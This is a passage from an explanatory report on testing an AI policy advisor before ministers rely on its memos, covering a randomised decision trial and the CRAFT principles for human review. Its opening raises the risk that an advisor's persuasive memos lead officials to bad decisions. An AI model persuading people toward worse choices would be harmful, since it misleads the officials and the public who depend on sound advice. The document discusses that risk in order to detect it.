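Experts may prefer a persuasive memo that leads to a bad choice, so the last test measures decisions. The developer would use past cases with known results, as in the editing experiment, and randomly give officials the trained advisor's memo, the original model's memo or no memo. In the earlier payoff example, good advice was worth 14 million per decision to a minister who would otherwise always extend the scheme. If officials followed the advice exactly, about 90 decisions would give an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Real officials would vary more, so the test would need more cases. The developer should also stop if the trained advisor's memos lead to worse decisions than the original model's, or if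 a few of them cause losses that no government would accept.

A good result on one test should not offset a failure on another, since allowing this is the main weakness of the weighted sum. After a failure, the developer should retrain the advisor and test it on new questions, because an advisor tested repeatedly on the same questions would eventually pass by luck.

### What human reviewers still have to do

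An advisor that passes every test will still write some bad memos, and a minister may act on one of them. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The paper offers no evidence that following them improves policy, but each principle describes work that remains after automatic scoring.

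Rigour requires people to check the model's information against original sources and test it with human expertise. For the wage-subsidy memo, a reviewer would confirm the 400 million in the budget document. An economist would then consider whether the regions without the scheme are a fair comparison, since no budget document can show this.

Under the principle of control, officials decide what to use the model for and keep the ability to work without it. Reviewers who no longer write memos may stop noticing when a forecast is missing. A department could have its staff write some memos without the model, which would preserve the skill and provide memos to compare with the advisor's in later tests.

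To judge fairness, reviewers must look for people and perspectives the model left out, such as the 26-year-olds missing from the wage-subsidy advice. Fourie and colleagues recommend getting the missing information from sources other than the model, which here could mean asking employers and older jobseekers.

Accountability means that a named person answers for each decision the model contributed to. That person has to explain the decision to the public, and cannot justify extending the scheme by citing the memo's factual precision.

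The last principle, transparency, calls for fuller disclosure as the model's role grows. Fourie and colleagues themselves disclose that a language model wrote the first draft of their summary table and helped with the final editing. If a model only corrected the grammar of the wage-subsidy memo, a short note would be enough. If it supplied the recommendation, the department should tell the minister which judgments came from the model and who reviewed them.
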